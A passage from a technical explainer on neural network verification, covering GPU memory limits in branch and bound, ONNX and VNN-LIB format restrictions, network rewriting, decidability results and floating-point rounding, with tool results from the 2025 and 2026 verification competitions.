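| Handwritten digits, 256 neurons per layer | 1.5 MB | 4,096 | 1,537 MB |
| CIFAR-100, large | 95 MB | none (proved at the root) | 4,611 MB |

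They attribute over 4 GB of the last figure to slopes. The tool proved this property without any splits, but it would have run out of memory on a 4 GB card.

They estimate that the slopes for the digit network take about 1.5 GB, essentially the whole peak. Their formula multiplies the numbers of layers, comparisons, subproblems and neurons, which gives 57 million slopes, or 0.23 GB, for six layers, nine comparisons and 4,096 subproblems. auto_LiRPA's default optimiser, Adam, also stores a gradient and two running averages for each slope, bringing the total to about 0.9 GB. The rest of the peak probably includes coefficient matrices, so the slopes may account for less of it than the 1.5 GB estimate implies.

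### Batches and open subproblems

During branch and bound, the GPU has to hold the coefficients and slopes for every subproblem in the current batch. In the digit experiment, increasing the batch from 512 to 4,096 subproblems added 1,326 MB of memory use, or about 0.37 MB per subproblem. At that rate, a 24 GB GPU can hold roughly 65,000 subproblems at once.

This kind of failure happens early in the search, when there are first enough open subproblems to fill a batch. A smaller batch prevents it without changing any bound, but the card then handles fewer subproblems per round. In ten rounds, the digit run processed 6,236 subproblems with the smaller batch and 49,888 with the larger one. MathWorks lists a default batch size of 64 but uses 1,000 in its ACAS Xu example, where the networks are tiny. Agate's developer reduced the batch size for competition benchmarks with large models.

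Splitting the digit network's weights between two cards didn't reduce peak memory. The weights take only 1.5 MB, and communication between the cards raised the peak on each from 212 to 216 MB.

The list of open subproblems can keep growing long after the batch size has stopped mattering, and how much it grows depends on the search order. For example, splitting the first ReLU in each of 20 copies of the two-ReLU network produces 1,048,576 final subproblems. A tool that takes one subproblem at a time and always continues with the newest never has more than 20 open. A tool that finishes each level of splits before starting the next has 524,288 open at its peak. Both tools bound the same subproblems and take about the same time.

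The algorithm in the tutorial by Li and colleagues takes a batch of the newest subproblems each time, which keeps the list of open subproblems short. Always picking the subproblem with the worst bound can leave far more of them open.

The tool can keep the list in main memory and copy only the current batch to the card. This gives it about five times as much room on the competition machine, but the copying takes time. If the list doubles at every level, that is enough for only two more levels.

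Memory use also depends on what the tool stores for each subproblem. If it splits inputs, it only needs the limits of the input box. For ACAS Xu that is ten numbers, or 40 bytes, so a million open subproblems take 40 MB. If it splits neurons and stores separate limits on every neuron for each subproblem, a network with 20,000 neurons needs 160 KB per subproblem, and a million of them take 160 GB. Keeping one shared copy of the root limits and a short list of splits for each subproblem avoids most of this storage, but the bounds are looser.

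### Programs in an outside solver

Some tools pass linear or integer programs to a separate solver, such as Gurobi or GLPK, which usually works in main memory. α,β-CROWN's developers use integer programs only for smaller networks.

A general solver stores every connection between two neurons as its own coefficient, even though a convolutional layer reuses the same weights at every position. VGG16 has 138 million parameters but about 15.5 billion connections. Each coefficient takes 8 bytes for its value and 4 for its position, so a linear program for the whole network takes about 186 GB before the solver starts. That is too much for the 128 GB machine. The competition's machine without a graphics card has 256 GB, which is enough to store the program, but the solver also needs memory for its own calculations.

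nnenum, a verifier that runs on the larger machine and entered the VGG16 benchmark, also has to represent large convolutional layers in main memory. Its developers changed how it handles sparse operations such as convolutions in 2026 so that they would use less.

An integer programming solver can also run out of memory late in the search, because it runs its own branch and bound and keeps its own list of open subproblems. Running several solvers at once uses more memory. An ADA Research script for running α,β-CROWN sets the number of parallel integer programming solvers to the number of processor cores. With 32 solvers on the 128 GB machine, each would have an average of 4 GB, so using fewer solvers can prevent a crash but makes the run slower.

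## Which networks and specifications can a verifier not handle at all?

A verifier can also stop before it computes any bounds because it can't handle something in the network or the specification. Someone then has to extend the verifier or rewrite the network or specification, and the rewritten problem can have a different answer.

### The two input files

Most verifiers read the network from a file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format and the specification from a file in VNN-LIB format.

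An ONNX file describes the network as a graph. Each node applies an operator, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and passes its result to later nodes. The file also stores the weights and a version number that fixes the set of available operators. The two-ReLU network, y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), can be a chain of four nodes:

1. MatMul turns x into the pair (x, x).
2. Add turns this pair into (x + 1, x).
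3. Relu applies the activation function to both numbers.
4. MatMul multiplies them by 1 and −1 and adds the results.

Another operator, Gemm, does the first two steps at once, so the same network can also be written as a chain of three nodes. A tool that supports MatMul and Add but not Gemm would accept the first file and reject the second.

A VNN-LIB file lists the conditions that define a counterexample. In version 1.0 of the language, X0 is the first input and Y0 the first output. The file for "y above −0.1" has three lines:

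```
(assert (>= X0 -2.0))
(assert (<= X0 2.0))
(assert (<= Y0 -0.1))
```

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the current version of the language, explains that version 1.0 never had a formal syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accept incompatible variants of the language. One tool can therefore reject a file that another reads, even if both could solve the problem it describes. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

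### Operators without a rule

Sometimes the missing rule is trivial. Dropout, for example, sets random values to zero during training and passes its input through unchanged afterwards. If an exported file still contains a Dropout node that the verifier doesn't recognise, the run fails, but the user can delete the node without changing the network's output.

Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, is much harder. It subtracts the mean of a list of values from each value, then divides the results by the standard deviation of the list. The mean and standard deviation both depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound a quotient. If its interval for the standard deviation includes zero, the quotient has no finite bound.

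Implementations avoid dividing by zero by adding a small constant, often 0.00001, to the variance. The divisor is then at least about 0.003, so a finite bound exists, but it can be too loose to help. For example, two values that each lie between −1 and 1 stay in that range after normalisation, but a tool that bounds the numerator exactly and the divisor separately gets a range of about −316 to 316.

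The α,β-CROWN team replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation in both networks of its vision transformer benchmark. After training, batch normalisation uses a constant mean and standard deviation, so it is linear and adds no relaxation error. The team also kept the networks small, with two and three layers, because transformers are difficult to verify. The team reports, in a description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, that the two networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly.

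The results on this benchmark are hard to interpret. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, while ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200. No tool found a counterexample, and the benchmark's proposers had removed most of the images for which an attack could find one, so the competition had no way to catch a false proof.

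The developers' own descriptions in the two competition reports name these architectures and operations:

| Tool | Architectures | Nonlinear operations |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | convolutional, residual, recurrent, transformer, general graphs | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions, max pooling |
| PyRAT | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor |
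| NNV | feedforward, convolutional, recurrent, image segmentation, graph networks | not listed |
| nnenum | ONNX linear layers, including convolutions; some residual connections since 2026 | ReLU |
| Bright | fully connected, convolutional | ReLU |

The lists are only a guide. For example, Bright's description doesn't mention skip connections, but Bright solved every instance of a benchmark whose networks have one.

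A verifier that has a rule for an operator may still not produce useful results. One 2026 benchmark has 45 questions about binary networks that recognise traffic signs. These networks use the sign function, which outputs only −1 or 1. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so a standard gradient attack has no direction to follow. Ladner and colleagues report that only three of the 13 tools gave correct answers, all of them counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 36, a new verifier called Vibecheck found 22, and PyRAT found one.

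SobolBox needs no rules for operators, so it can handle architectures that other tools reject, but its UNSAT answers are only estimates. On a 2026 benchmark of image generators, some of them transformers, it gave 19 correct answers and two incorrect ones.

### Graphs with an unexpected shape

A tool may support every operator in a network but not the way they are connected. A two-level lattice network, for example, has several parallel computation paths. Many tools accept only fully connected networks, so James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, who proposed a benchmark of lattice networks, stacked the paths into a single fully connected network that computes the same function but has many zeros in its weight matrices.

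A user can remove a skip connection in a similar way. Suppose a later layer of the two-ReLU network also needs the original input x. The first layer can have an extra neuron, ReLU(x + 2), and the later layer can subtract 2. Since x is never below −2 in the input set, the neuron is always active, so the subtraction recovers x exactly and the neuron adds no relaxation error. The rewritten network would be wrong for x below −2, but the specification doesn't cover those inputs.

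Branches that depend on the input are harder to verify. A learned index is a set of neural networks that predicts where a database has stored a record. In the original design, the networks form a tree, and the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. The NN4Sys benchmark describes this switch as "inconvenient/unsupported to verify" and instead uses one larger network trained to do the whole job, so a proof about the larger network doesn't apply to the tree.

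If each second-stage network handles a fixed range of the first network's output, the user could check the original tree, without changing it, by splitting the question into cases. For each second-stage network, the user would ask whether some input makes the first network select it and also makes its prediction too inaccurate. If every answer is UNSAT, the property holds for the tree. However, each question involves two networks, and many tools accept only one.

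Output shapes that depend on the input cause a related problem, because a verifier reasons about all the inputs in a set together and would have to handle several array sizes in the same run. Agate could not process such shapes in 2026.

### Conditions that the language cannot state

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumes a single network with one input array and one output array. Conditions usually limit the inputs and outputs separately.

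The LinearizeNN benchmark needs a condition that relates a network's inputs to its outputs. Its networks include a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, and a set of linear models approximates this controller. The verifier must check whether the controller's output stays within a given error of the linear model's output, which changes with the input. The proposers added a skip connection that carries the input to the end of the network, then a linear layer that combines it with the controller's output. The specification then only needs to limit the outputs of the new layer.

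This encoding can also make the proof easier. Take the property "y is above x/2 − 0.1" for the two-ReLU network, which is true with a margin of 0.1. A tool that bounds y and x/2 separately can't prove it, even with exact bounds, because y can be as low as 0 and x/2 as high as 1. If the network has the output z = y − x/2 instead, CROWN with its usual slope gives

z ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 2)/2 − x/2 = 0,

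which proves the property at the root.

The power-flow benchmark, ml4acopf, moves much more of the specification into the network. Its networks predict settings for an electricity grid, and the question is how far the predictions can violate the grid's physical constraints. These constraints contain sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB doesn't have, so the proposers followed the predicting network with a second component that computes the violations using trigonometric, quadratic and sigmoid functions.

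This solves the language problem, but the verifier needs sound bounds for all these functions. In 2025, fewer than half of the teams voted to include the benchmark in the regular track. In 2026 it was in that track, and α,β-CROWN solved 68 of its 69 instances, PyRAT solved 40 and NNV solved 19. The developers of CORA, Bright, ACT and nnenum did not enter their tools for it.

Version 1.0 also can't describe two runs of the same network. Monotonicity, for example, means that a larger input never produces a smaller output, so a counterexample consists of two inputs. Users worked around this by merging two copies of the network into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then checks a different file from the deployed one and can't share bounds between the copies.

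### What version 2.0 changes

A version 2.0 file starts by declaring its networks, with a name, a number type and an array shape for each input and output. After a line with the version number, the file for "y above x/2 − 0.1" reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,1])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 2.0))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] (+ (* 0.5 X[0,0]) -0.1)))
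```

The last line relates the output to the input directly, so the network needs no skip connection. A file can also declare several networks, or several inputs and outputs for one network, and set conditions on values inside a network. It can mark two networks as the same, or as having the same structure with different weights, so that a solver can reuse its bounds from one for the other.

Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, but Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints. Both may be right about different tools, because version 1.0 had no formal syntax and each tool's parser determined what a user could write.

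Some restrictions remain:

- The only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication. The power-flow constraints still have to be part of the network.
- Both sides of a comparison must have the same number type. A file therefore can't directly compare the output of a 32-bit network with that of its 16-bit copy, unless it treats both as networks over the real numbers.
- If the network files use different versions of the ONNX operator set, the solver should report an error.
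- A file has to use the type "real" to permit a tool to ignore floating-point rounding. Many current verifiers do ignore it, so strictly they can't answer a query that specifies 32-bit numbers.

ONNX has no formal semantics, so what an operator computes depends partly on the program that runs it. A working group began writing a formal semantics for part of the format in 2024 but has not announced a release date.

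All 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 had specifications in both version 1.0 and version 2.0, and tools used the version 1.0 file if they met something unfamiliar in the version 2.0 file. Four benchmarks in the extended track had only version 2.0 files, so tools could not do this. Judging by their names, these four involve monotonicity, pairs of networks with the same structure, nonlinear conditions and several kinds of input. Six of the 13 tools gave at least one correct answer on them. α,β-CROWN answered all 200 questions, and Vibecheck answered 187. Some of the other teams, including NeuralSAT's, had entered only the regular track.

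### How many benchmarks the tools cover

The competition reports count the regular benchmarks in which each tool participated:

| Tool | 2025, out of 16 | 2026, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 16 | 24 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 22 |
| PyRAT | 15 | 24 |
| NNV | 15 | 19 |
| CORA | 14 | 13 |
| nnenum | 11 | 13 |
| SobolBox | 9 | 11 |
| Vibecheck | not entered | 25 |
| n2v | not entered | 21 |
| Agate | not entered | 18 |
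| SuperSimple | not entered | 17 |
| ACT | not entered | 12 |
| Bright | not entered | 11 |

Vibecheck's 25 must be a mistake, or it includes something besides the regular benchmarks. The detailed results list it on all 24.

These figures don't directly measure which networks a tool supports. In 2026, each tool's count equals the number of benchmarks where the detailed results list it, or is one higher. Ladner and colleagues leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance, so a missing benchmark can mean that the tool read the networks but was too slow.

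CORA's team entered 17 regular benchmarks in 2026 but has results on only 13. The other four include CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which the team also entered in 2025, so missing support probably isn't the reason. SuperSimple has no results on the lattice networks, although these are fully connected ReLU networks, which its bounding library supports.

A tool can also appear in the count without giving correct answers. Agate participated in 18 benchmarks but gave correct results on only four, because a bug made its counterexamples invalid.

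The 2025 figures leave out the hardest operators. That year's regular track included only benchmarks that at least half of the teams had voted for, which excluded the power-flow networks and the vision transformers. The 2026 figures are a better test because that year's regular track included both.

### Extending the tool

A developer can add a rule for the missing operator and leave the network file as it is. For bound propagation, the rule needs a lower and an upper line that are valid over the operator's whole input range. The floor function, which rounds down to an integer, has simple ones:

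t − 1 ≤ floor(t) ≤ t.

If floor(t) does not jump within the range, it is constant there and the tool can use its exact value. The developer has to get these lines right, because a wrong one can make the verifier prove false properties.

Writing such rules may be getting quicker. Vibecheck's developers built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It finished second in the 2026 regular track with no penalties for incorrect answers. This is some evidence that its rules are sound, although the competition doesn't catch every false proof.

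### Rewriting the network

A user who can't change the tool can often replace an unsupported operator with supported ones. For example, the Clip operator limits a number to a range, and clipping t to between 0 and 1 gives the same result as ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1). Setting t = x + 1 gives the two-ReLU network.

How Clip is replaced affects the proof. A tool with its own rule for Clip would get the exact range of 0 to 1, while α-CROWN's lower bound for the two-ReLU version is −0.5. A better replacement is ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − t)), which plain intervals bound exactly.

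If the rewritten network computes the same function on the whole input set, both SAT and UNSAT answers apply to the original. This is true of the stacked lattice networks and of LinearizeNN's extra layers. It is also true of the power-flow benchmark if the added component computes the violations correctly. If the component contains a wrong formula, the verifier will correctly answer a query about a different property from the intended one.

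"The same function" here means the same in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the neuron that carries x past a layer as ReLU(x + 2) − 2 returns 0 for x = 0.00000001, because x + 2 rounds to 2. Such rounding errors matter only if the margin is tiny.

### Rewritten networks that differ from the original

An approximate replacement can still be enough for a proof if someone can bound its error. Suppose the two-ReLU network replaces a network f that has an unsupported activation function, and their outputs never differ by more than 0.05 on the input set. To prove that f stays above −0.1, it is enough to prove that the two-ReLU network stays above −0.05, which is true. If the outputs could differ by as much as 0.2, the user would have to prove that the two-ReLU network stays above 0.1. This is false, so the replacement can't show whether f stays above −0.1.

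LinearizeNN's specifications provide an error bound of this kind. The verifier has to prove that the controller stays close to its linear models, so that later calculations can use the linear models instead.

Other rewrites preserve only one of the two answers. If the new question allows more counterexamples than the original, an UNSAT answer also holds for the original, but a SAT answer may not. For example, the specification for "y is never negative" contains the strict inequality y < 0. Agate could not read strict inequalities in 2026, so a user might write y ≤ 0 instead. The answer is then SAT because y = 0 at x = −1.5, even though y is never negative.

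The safeNLP benchmark does something similar with its input sets. Its networks are small classifiers of sentences that a language model has already turned into lists of numbers. The proposers generate variations of a sentence and use the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists as the input set. A proof for the box covers every variation they generated, but a counterexample may be a point in the box that doesn't correspond to any sentence. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes.

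If nobody has bounded the error introduced by rewriting a network, a verifier's answer applies only to the rewritten version. This is the case for the vision transformers with batch normalisation and for the single network that replaces the learned index. A benchmark about the stability of a small quadrotor replaces the quadrotor's physics with a ReLU network trained to imitate them, and its description gives no limit on the error, so a proof applies only to the imitation. An engineer who can deploy the replacement, such as the transformer with batch normalisation, doesn't need to verify the original.

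If a verifier returns SAT for a rewritten network, the user can check the answer by running the original network on the counterexample. If it returns UNSAT, running both networks on many inputs can reveal a mistake in the rewriting but can't rule one out. A verifier that supports the original network could bound the largest difference between the two, which works if the obstacle was in the specification. If the obstacle was an unsupported operator, the user needs a different tool or a proof by hand.

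## When would even unlimited time end without a verdict?

Even with unlimited time and memory, a verifier that supports every operator in the network and can read the specification may never produce a proof or a counterexample. It may have nothing left to split, the margin may be zero, or rounding errors may be larger than the margin. For some activation functions, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always give an answer.

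### Tools that stop at a fixed bound

SuperSimple never splits, so its lower bound on the output of the two-ReLU network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) stays at −0.5 however long it runs, which is too low to prove that y is above −0.1.

According to its developer's description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, SobolBox searches for counterexamples with a randomised method when a benchmark has binary inputs and outputs. In this mode it never reports UNSAT, the verdict that a property holds, so every run on a true property ends inconclusively.

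A tool that does split can also reach a fixed bound if it splits only ReLUs and the error comes from another operation. Take the network ReLU(a) + b·b, with a and b between −1 and 1. Its lowest value is 0. A tool that treats b·b as a product of two separate variables bounds it below by −1, and the ReLU adds at least 0, so the bound before splitting is −1. Splitting the ReLU into a ≥ 0 and a < 0 leaves the bound at −1 in both halves. No unstable ReLU remains to split, so the tool can't prove that the output is above −0.1.

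Splitting b at 0 solves the problem, because the two factors then have the same sign in each half and the product's lower bound rises to 0.

### Splitting any nonlinear function

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended branch and bound to such cases. Its method, GenBaB, can split the range of any value that feeds a nonlinear function, including the factors of a product. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN.

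The only sensible place to split a ReLU is its kink at 0. For a curved activation such as tanh, the midpoint of the input interval is often a poor choice. If the input lies between −1 and 9, the midpoint is 4, where tanh is already within 0.001 of its limit of 1, so splitting there leaves almost the whole bend in the lower half.

GenBaB therefore chooses its splitting points before verification starts. For each pair of limits on a fine grid, it finds the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides, and stores the result in a table. During the search, it looks up the nearest entry. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 761 seconds for an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), and is done only once per model.

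GenBaB chooses which value to split by recomputing the bounding lines of the functions that the value feeds into and estimating the new output bound. To save time, it reuses linear bounds on each value in terms of the network's input that it stored at the root of the search tree. The older BaBSR rule ignores part of this calculation.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation of 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds. They removed every question that plain CROWN could prove or an attack could refute, and kept up to 100 of the rest. The middle column uses an adapted BaBSR rule and always splits at the midpoint.

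| Network | No splitting | Simple splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 500 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 100 | 44 | 64 | 82 |

A longer time limit would not raise the first column, because those runs end when the slopes stop improving, but it could raise the other two.

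Most of the benefit of splitting on vision transformers came from splitting ReLUs, even though these networks also contain products, quotients and exponentials. On a transformer with one layer and three attention heads, there were 67 properties for which an attack had found no counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 1 of them without splitting, 47 when it split only ReLUs and 49 when it split every nonlinear function.

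The power-flow networks, which contain sines, squares and products, gave a clearer result. An attack refuted one of the 23 properties. Of the other 22, α,β-CROWN proved 16 without splitting and 18 or 21 when it split only ReLUs, depending on the rule for choosing them. GenBaB proved all 22. These runs had time limits, so the results don't show whether the ReLU-only search had no ReLUs left to split or just ran out of time.

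GenBaB doesn't always help within the time limit. On a nine-layer sigmoid network for handwritten digits, it proved 62 of 100 properties, as many as without splitting, although the attack had ruled out only 8. Shi and colleagues attribute this to root bounds that are too loose.

### How narrow the pieces must be

Unlike a ReLU, a curved activation function keeps some relaxation error after every split, but the error shrinks quickly. For tanh, the straight line joining the ends of a piece of width w is never more than 0.1w² from the curve, so halving the width divides this bound by four.

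Suppose the bound for the whole network behaves in the same way, so that on any piece of the input set that is w wide in every direction, it is at most Cw² below the true minimum. The constant C depends on the weights and the depth, and it can be large. If the property holds with margin m, the true minimum on every piece exceeds the threshold by at least m. The bound also exceeds the threshold when Cw² is less than m, so pieces narrower than √(m/C) are enough to prove the property.

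The table gives the number of pieces for C = 1 and an input box with sides of length 1:

| Margin | Width of a piece | Pieces, 2 inputs | Pieces, 6 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 trillion |
| 0 | 0 | no finite number | no finite number |

α,β-CROWN handled 1.2 million subproblems per second on the lsnc benchmark. At that rate, a trillion pieces would take about ten days. Interval bounds need more pieces because their error is proportional to w instead of w². With a margin of 0.01 and the same constant, they would need 10,000 pieces for two inputs and a trillion for six.

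So with unlimited time and exact arithmetic, a tool that splits every nonlinear function will prove any property with a positive margin. It will also refute any property with a negative margin. The network is continuous, so inputs close enough to the worst one also violate the property, and a fine enough set of test points will include one of them.

### Why the search usually needs fewer pieces

These counts assume that the tool cuts the whole box equally finely. The search normally cuts finely only near the worst inputs. Where the property holds by a margin g, a piece of width √(g/C) is narrow enough, and g is small only in some places.

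Suppose a tool bounds f(x) = (x − ⅓)² for x between 0 and 1 by treating it as the product of x − ⅓ with itself. On a piece where x − ⅓ runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the best combination of the two lower planes gives a lower bound of l·u. On the full interval, this is −⅓ × ⅔, or about −0.22. On a piece entirely to one side of ⅓, the bound is positive.

Each time the tool halves the piece containing ⅓, one half is proved and the other has a bound four times closer to zero:

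| Property | Margin | Halvings | Pieces in the search | Pieces if all were equally narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f above −0.01 | 0.01 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| f above −0.0001 | 0.0001 | 6 | 7 | 64 |
| f above −0.000001 | 0.000001 | 9 | 10 | 512 |
| f never negative | 0 | never ends | | |

A similar saving is possible with more inputs if the function rises quadratically from a single worst point. The allowed width then grows in proportion to the distance from that point, so each doubling of the distance adds about the same number of pieces. The number added per doubling still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

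The saving is smaller if the worst inputs fill a whole region. In the two-ReLU network, for example, y is 0 everywhere from x = −2 to x = −1. A curved network with a flat region like this may need narrow pieces across all of it, unless the relaxation is exact there.

### A margin of zero

The last property in the table, "f never negative", is true, but its margin is zero. After ten halvings the bound is about −0.0000002, and it stays below zero however long the search runs. A split at ⅓ would end the run, since both parts would have a bound of 0, but repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1 never gives a split at ⅓.

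The property "f above 0" causes the opposite problem. It is false, but its only counterexample is x = ⅓, which a binary floating-point number can't represent exactly. The search never finds a proof because none exists, and it never tests the counterexample.

Trained weights rarely give a margin of exactly zero by chance. A zero margin is more common when somebody writes a property about a limit that the network reaches by design. For example, the two-ReLU network clips x + 1 to between 0 and 1, so "y is never above 1" has a margin of zero. Neuron splitting proves this property in exact arithmetic, because both neurons become linear.

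### What is known about decidability

A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in a finite number of steps. Splitting and bounding is not such an algorithm for curved networks, because it can run forever on zero-margin cases. An algorithm that works with exact formulas might still decide every instance.

Given enough time, a verifier can always reach a verdict on a ReLU network with a linear specification. Neuron splitting leaves a finite list of cases, each with only linear conditions, and a linear programming method that uses exact fractions can settle each one, even when the margin is zero.

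Verification is also decidable when a network multiplies variables. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) builds on a classical result that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparison. This covers (x − ⅓)² and the square root in layer normalisation, because s = √v means that s is not negative and s² = v. The general algorithms are too slow for networks of useful size.

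Sigmoid, tanh and softmax use the exponential function, which these operations can't express. The logician Alfred Tarski asked whether the statements remain decidable when the exponential function is added, a question that has been open since the 1950s. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that they do if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved claim in number theory, is true.

Isac and colleagues prove that verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations is decidable exactly when Tarski's problem is. NLReLU(t) is ln(ReLU(t) + 1).

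One direction of the proof replaces sigmoid and the other functions with equations that use the exponential. For example, s = sigmoid(t) holds exactly when s(eᵗ + 1) = eᵗ. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore also verify these networks.

For the other direction, Isac and colleagues show how a verifier that always terminates with the right answer could solve Tarski's problem. The verifier would need to handle logarithms and products of variables, and the activation functions supply both. For any u between 0 and 1,

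sigmoid⁻¹(u) − 2 tanh⁻¹(u) + NLReLU(u) = ln u.

Since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, a formula that can express logarithms and sums can also express products. A known theorem then reduces Tarski's problem to formulas of this kind.

This second direction needs NLReLU, which few networks use, and Isac and colleagues hoped to remove that requirement. Without NLReLU, they have only the first direction, so verifying networks with just sigmoid and tanh could be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not. *Verisig* (2018), which describes a tool for systems with neural network controllers, proves decidability for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on their weights.

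Adding the exponential and sine, with the constants π and ln 2, makes the theory undecidable. The proof doesn't carry over directly to a sine network on a box. A formula can use sine's infinitely many zeros over the real numbers to pick out the whole numbers, but a bounded range contains only finitely many of those zeros. GenBaB's results on the power-flow networks show that many individual questions with sines are easy enough to answer.

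Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification can become undecidable when a ReLU network controls a system over time. The question can then cover an unlimited number of steps, whereas the usual verification question covers one pass through the network.

### Accepting a small error

Allowing a small error makes the problem decidable for sigmoid and tanh networks, which *Verisig* describes as δ-decidability. The algorithm loosens every condition by a small positive number δ and checks whether any input satisfies the loosened conditions. If none does, none satisfies the original ones, so the property is proved. If some input does, it may only come close to violating the property. For "f is never negative", the algorithm could report a near violation however small δ is, even though the property is true.

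Isac and colleagues cite a result that finding a network's highest output to within an error ε is NP-complete for activation functions with a limited slope, which include ReLU and sigmoid. They also show that any question with a linear specification on the outputs can be turned into a question about whether one output reaches zero. This takes a few extra neurons and one extra input. For example, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 both hold exactly when

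−ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) ≥ 0.

The error tolerance then applies to this final output. It resolves the zero-margin cases by permitting either answer.

### Rounding in the network

All of these results assume exact arithmetic. Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, and the computer rounds after every operation. The order of operations can therefore affect the result. For example, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

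For example, the two-ReLU network satisfies the property "y is never above 1" in exact arithmetic but can violate it in 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 1 + 3 × 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000036, 32-bit arithmetic rounds x + 1 up to 2.00000048, and subtracting x gives y = 1.00000012. The same calculation in 64-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). SoftSign never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

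A verifier could instead analyse the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Verification is then always decidable in principle, because there are only finitely many floating-point inputs. A single 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, and Manino and colleagues used exhaustive testing to establish the correct answers for individual activation functions. Two inputs have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second.

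Existing software verifiers do not do much better. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% and an incorrect one on 3%, and left about 86% undecided. The study also found that they can't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

### Rounding in the verifier

The verifier's own calculations also contain rounding errors. It can allow for them with outward rounding, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

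Suppose a computer keeps three decimal places and the tool needs to show that ⅔ − 0.667 is not negative. The true value is about −0.0003, so the claim is false. Rounding ⅔ to the nearest value gives 0.667 and a difference of 0, which looks like a proof. Rounding down gives 0.666 and a difference of −0.001, so the tool correctly reports no proof.

Outward rounding can likewise prevent a tool from proving true properties with tiny margins. Splitting further may not help, because every subproblem has its own rounding error. In the (x − ⅓)² example, the relaxation gap after eleven halvings is about 0.00000005. Rounding a number just above 1 to 32 bits can introduce an error of 0.00000006, so the sign of the bound may be meaningless if the calculation involves numbers near 1. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic reduces the error but does not remove it.

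PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for their tool on ordinary processors. They don't make this claim for its graphics processor mode.

Linear and integer programming solvers also use tolerances. By default, Gurobi accepts a solution that breaks a constraint by up to 0.000001 and treats a variable within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. An integer program represents an unstable ReLU with a variable a that is 0 or 1 and the constraint that the output is at most u·a, where u is the neuron's upper bound. If u is 1,000 and the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero, a supposedly inactive neuron can still output 0.01. The solver may then report a violation that the actual network doesn't have. A tool that replays the input through the network will reject this counterexample, but it still has no proof that the property holds.

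### The two scorings of 2025

The organisers of the 2025 competition found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the results twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the specification with no tolerance when the organisers replayed it. The second allowed a tolerance of 0.000001.

Kaulen and colleagues report these counts for the regular track:

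| Tool | Incorrect, zero tolerance | Incorrect, small tolerance | UNSAT, zero tolerance | UNSAT, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 810 | 810 |

For every tool, the number of UNSAT answers fell by exactly as much as the number of incorrect results rose, because the second scoring rejected proofs that the first had accepted. As a result, NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking.

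The table doesn't show which proofs were wrong. A property may be false, with a real counterexample that narrowly missed the threshold on replay. Or it may be true by a tiny margin, and the tolerance accepted an input that doesn't violate it. For the property "y is never above 1", a tolerance of 0.000001 would make every x above 0 a counterexample, because y = 1 would count as a violation.

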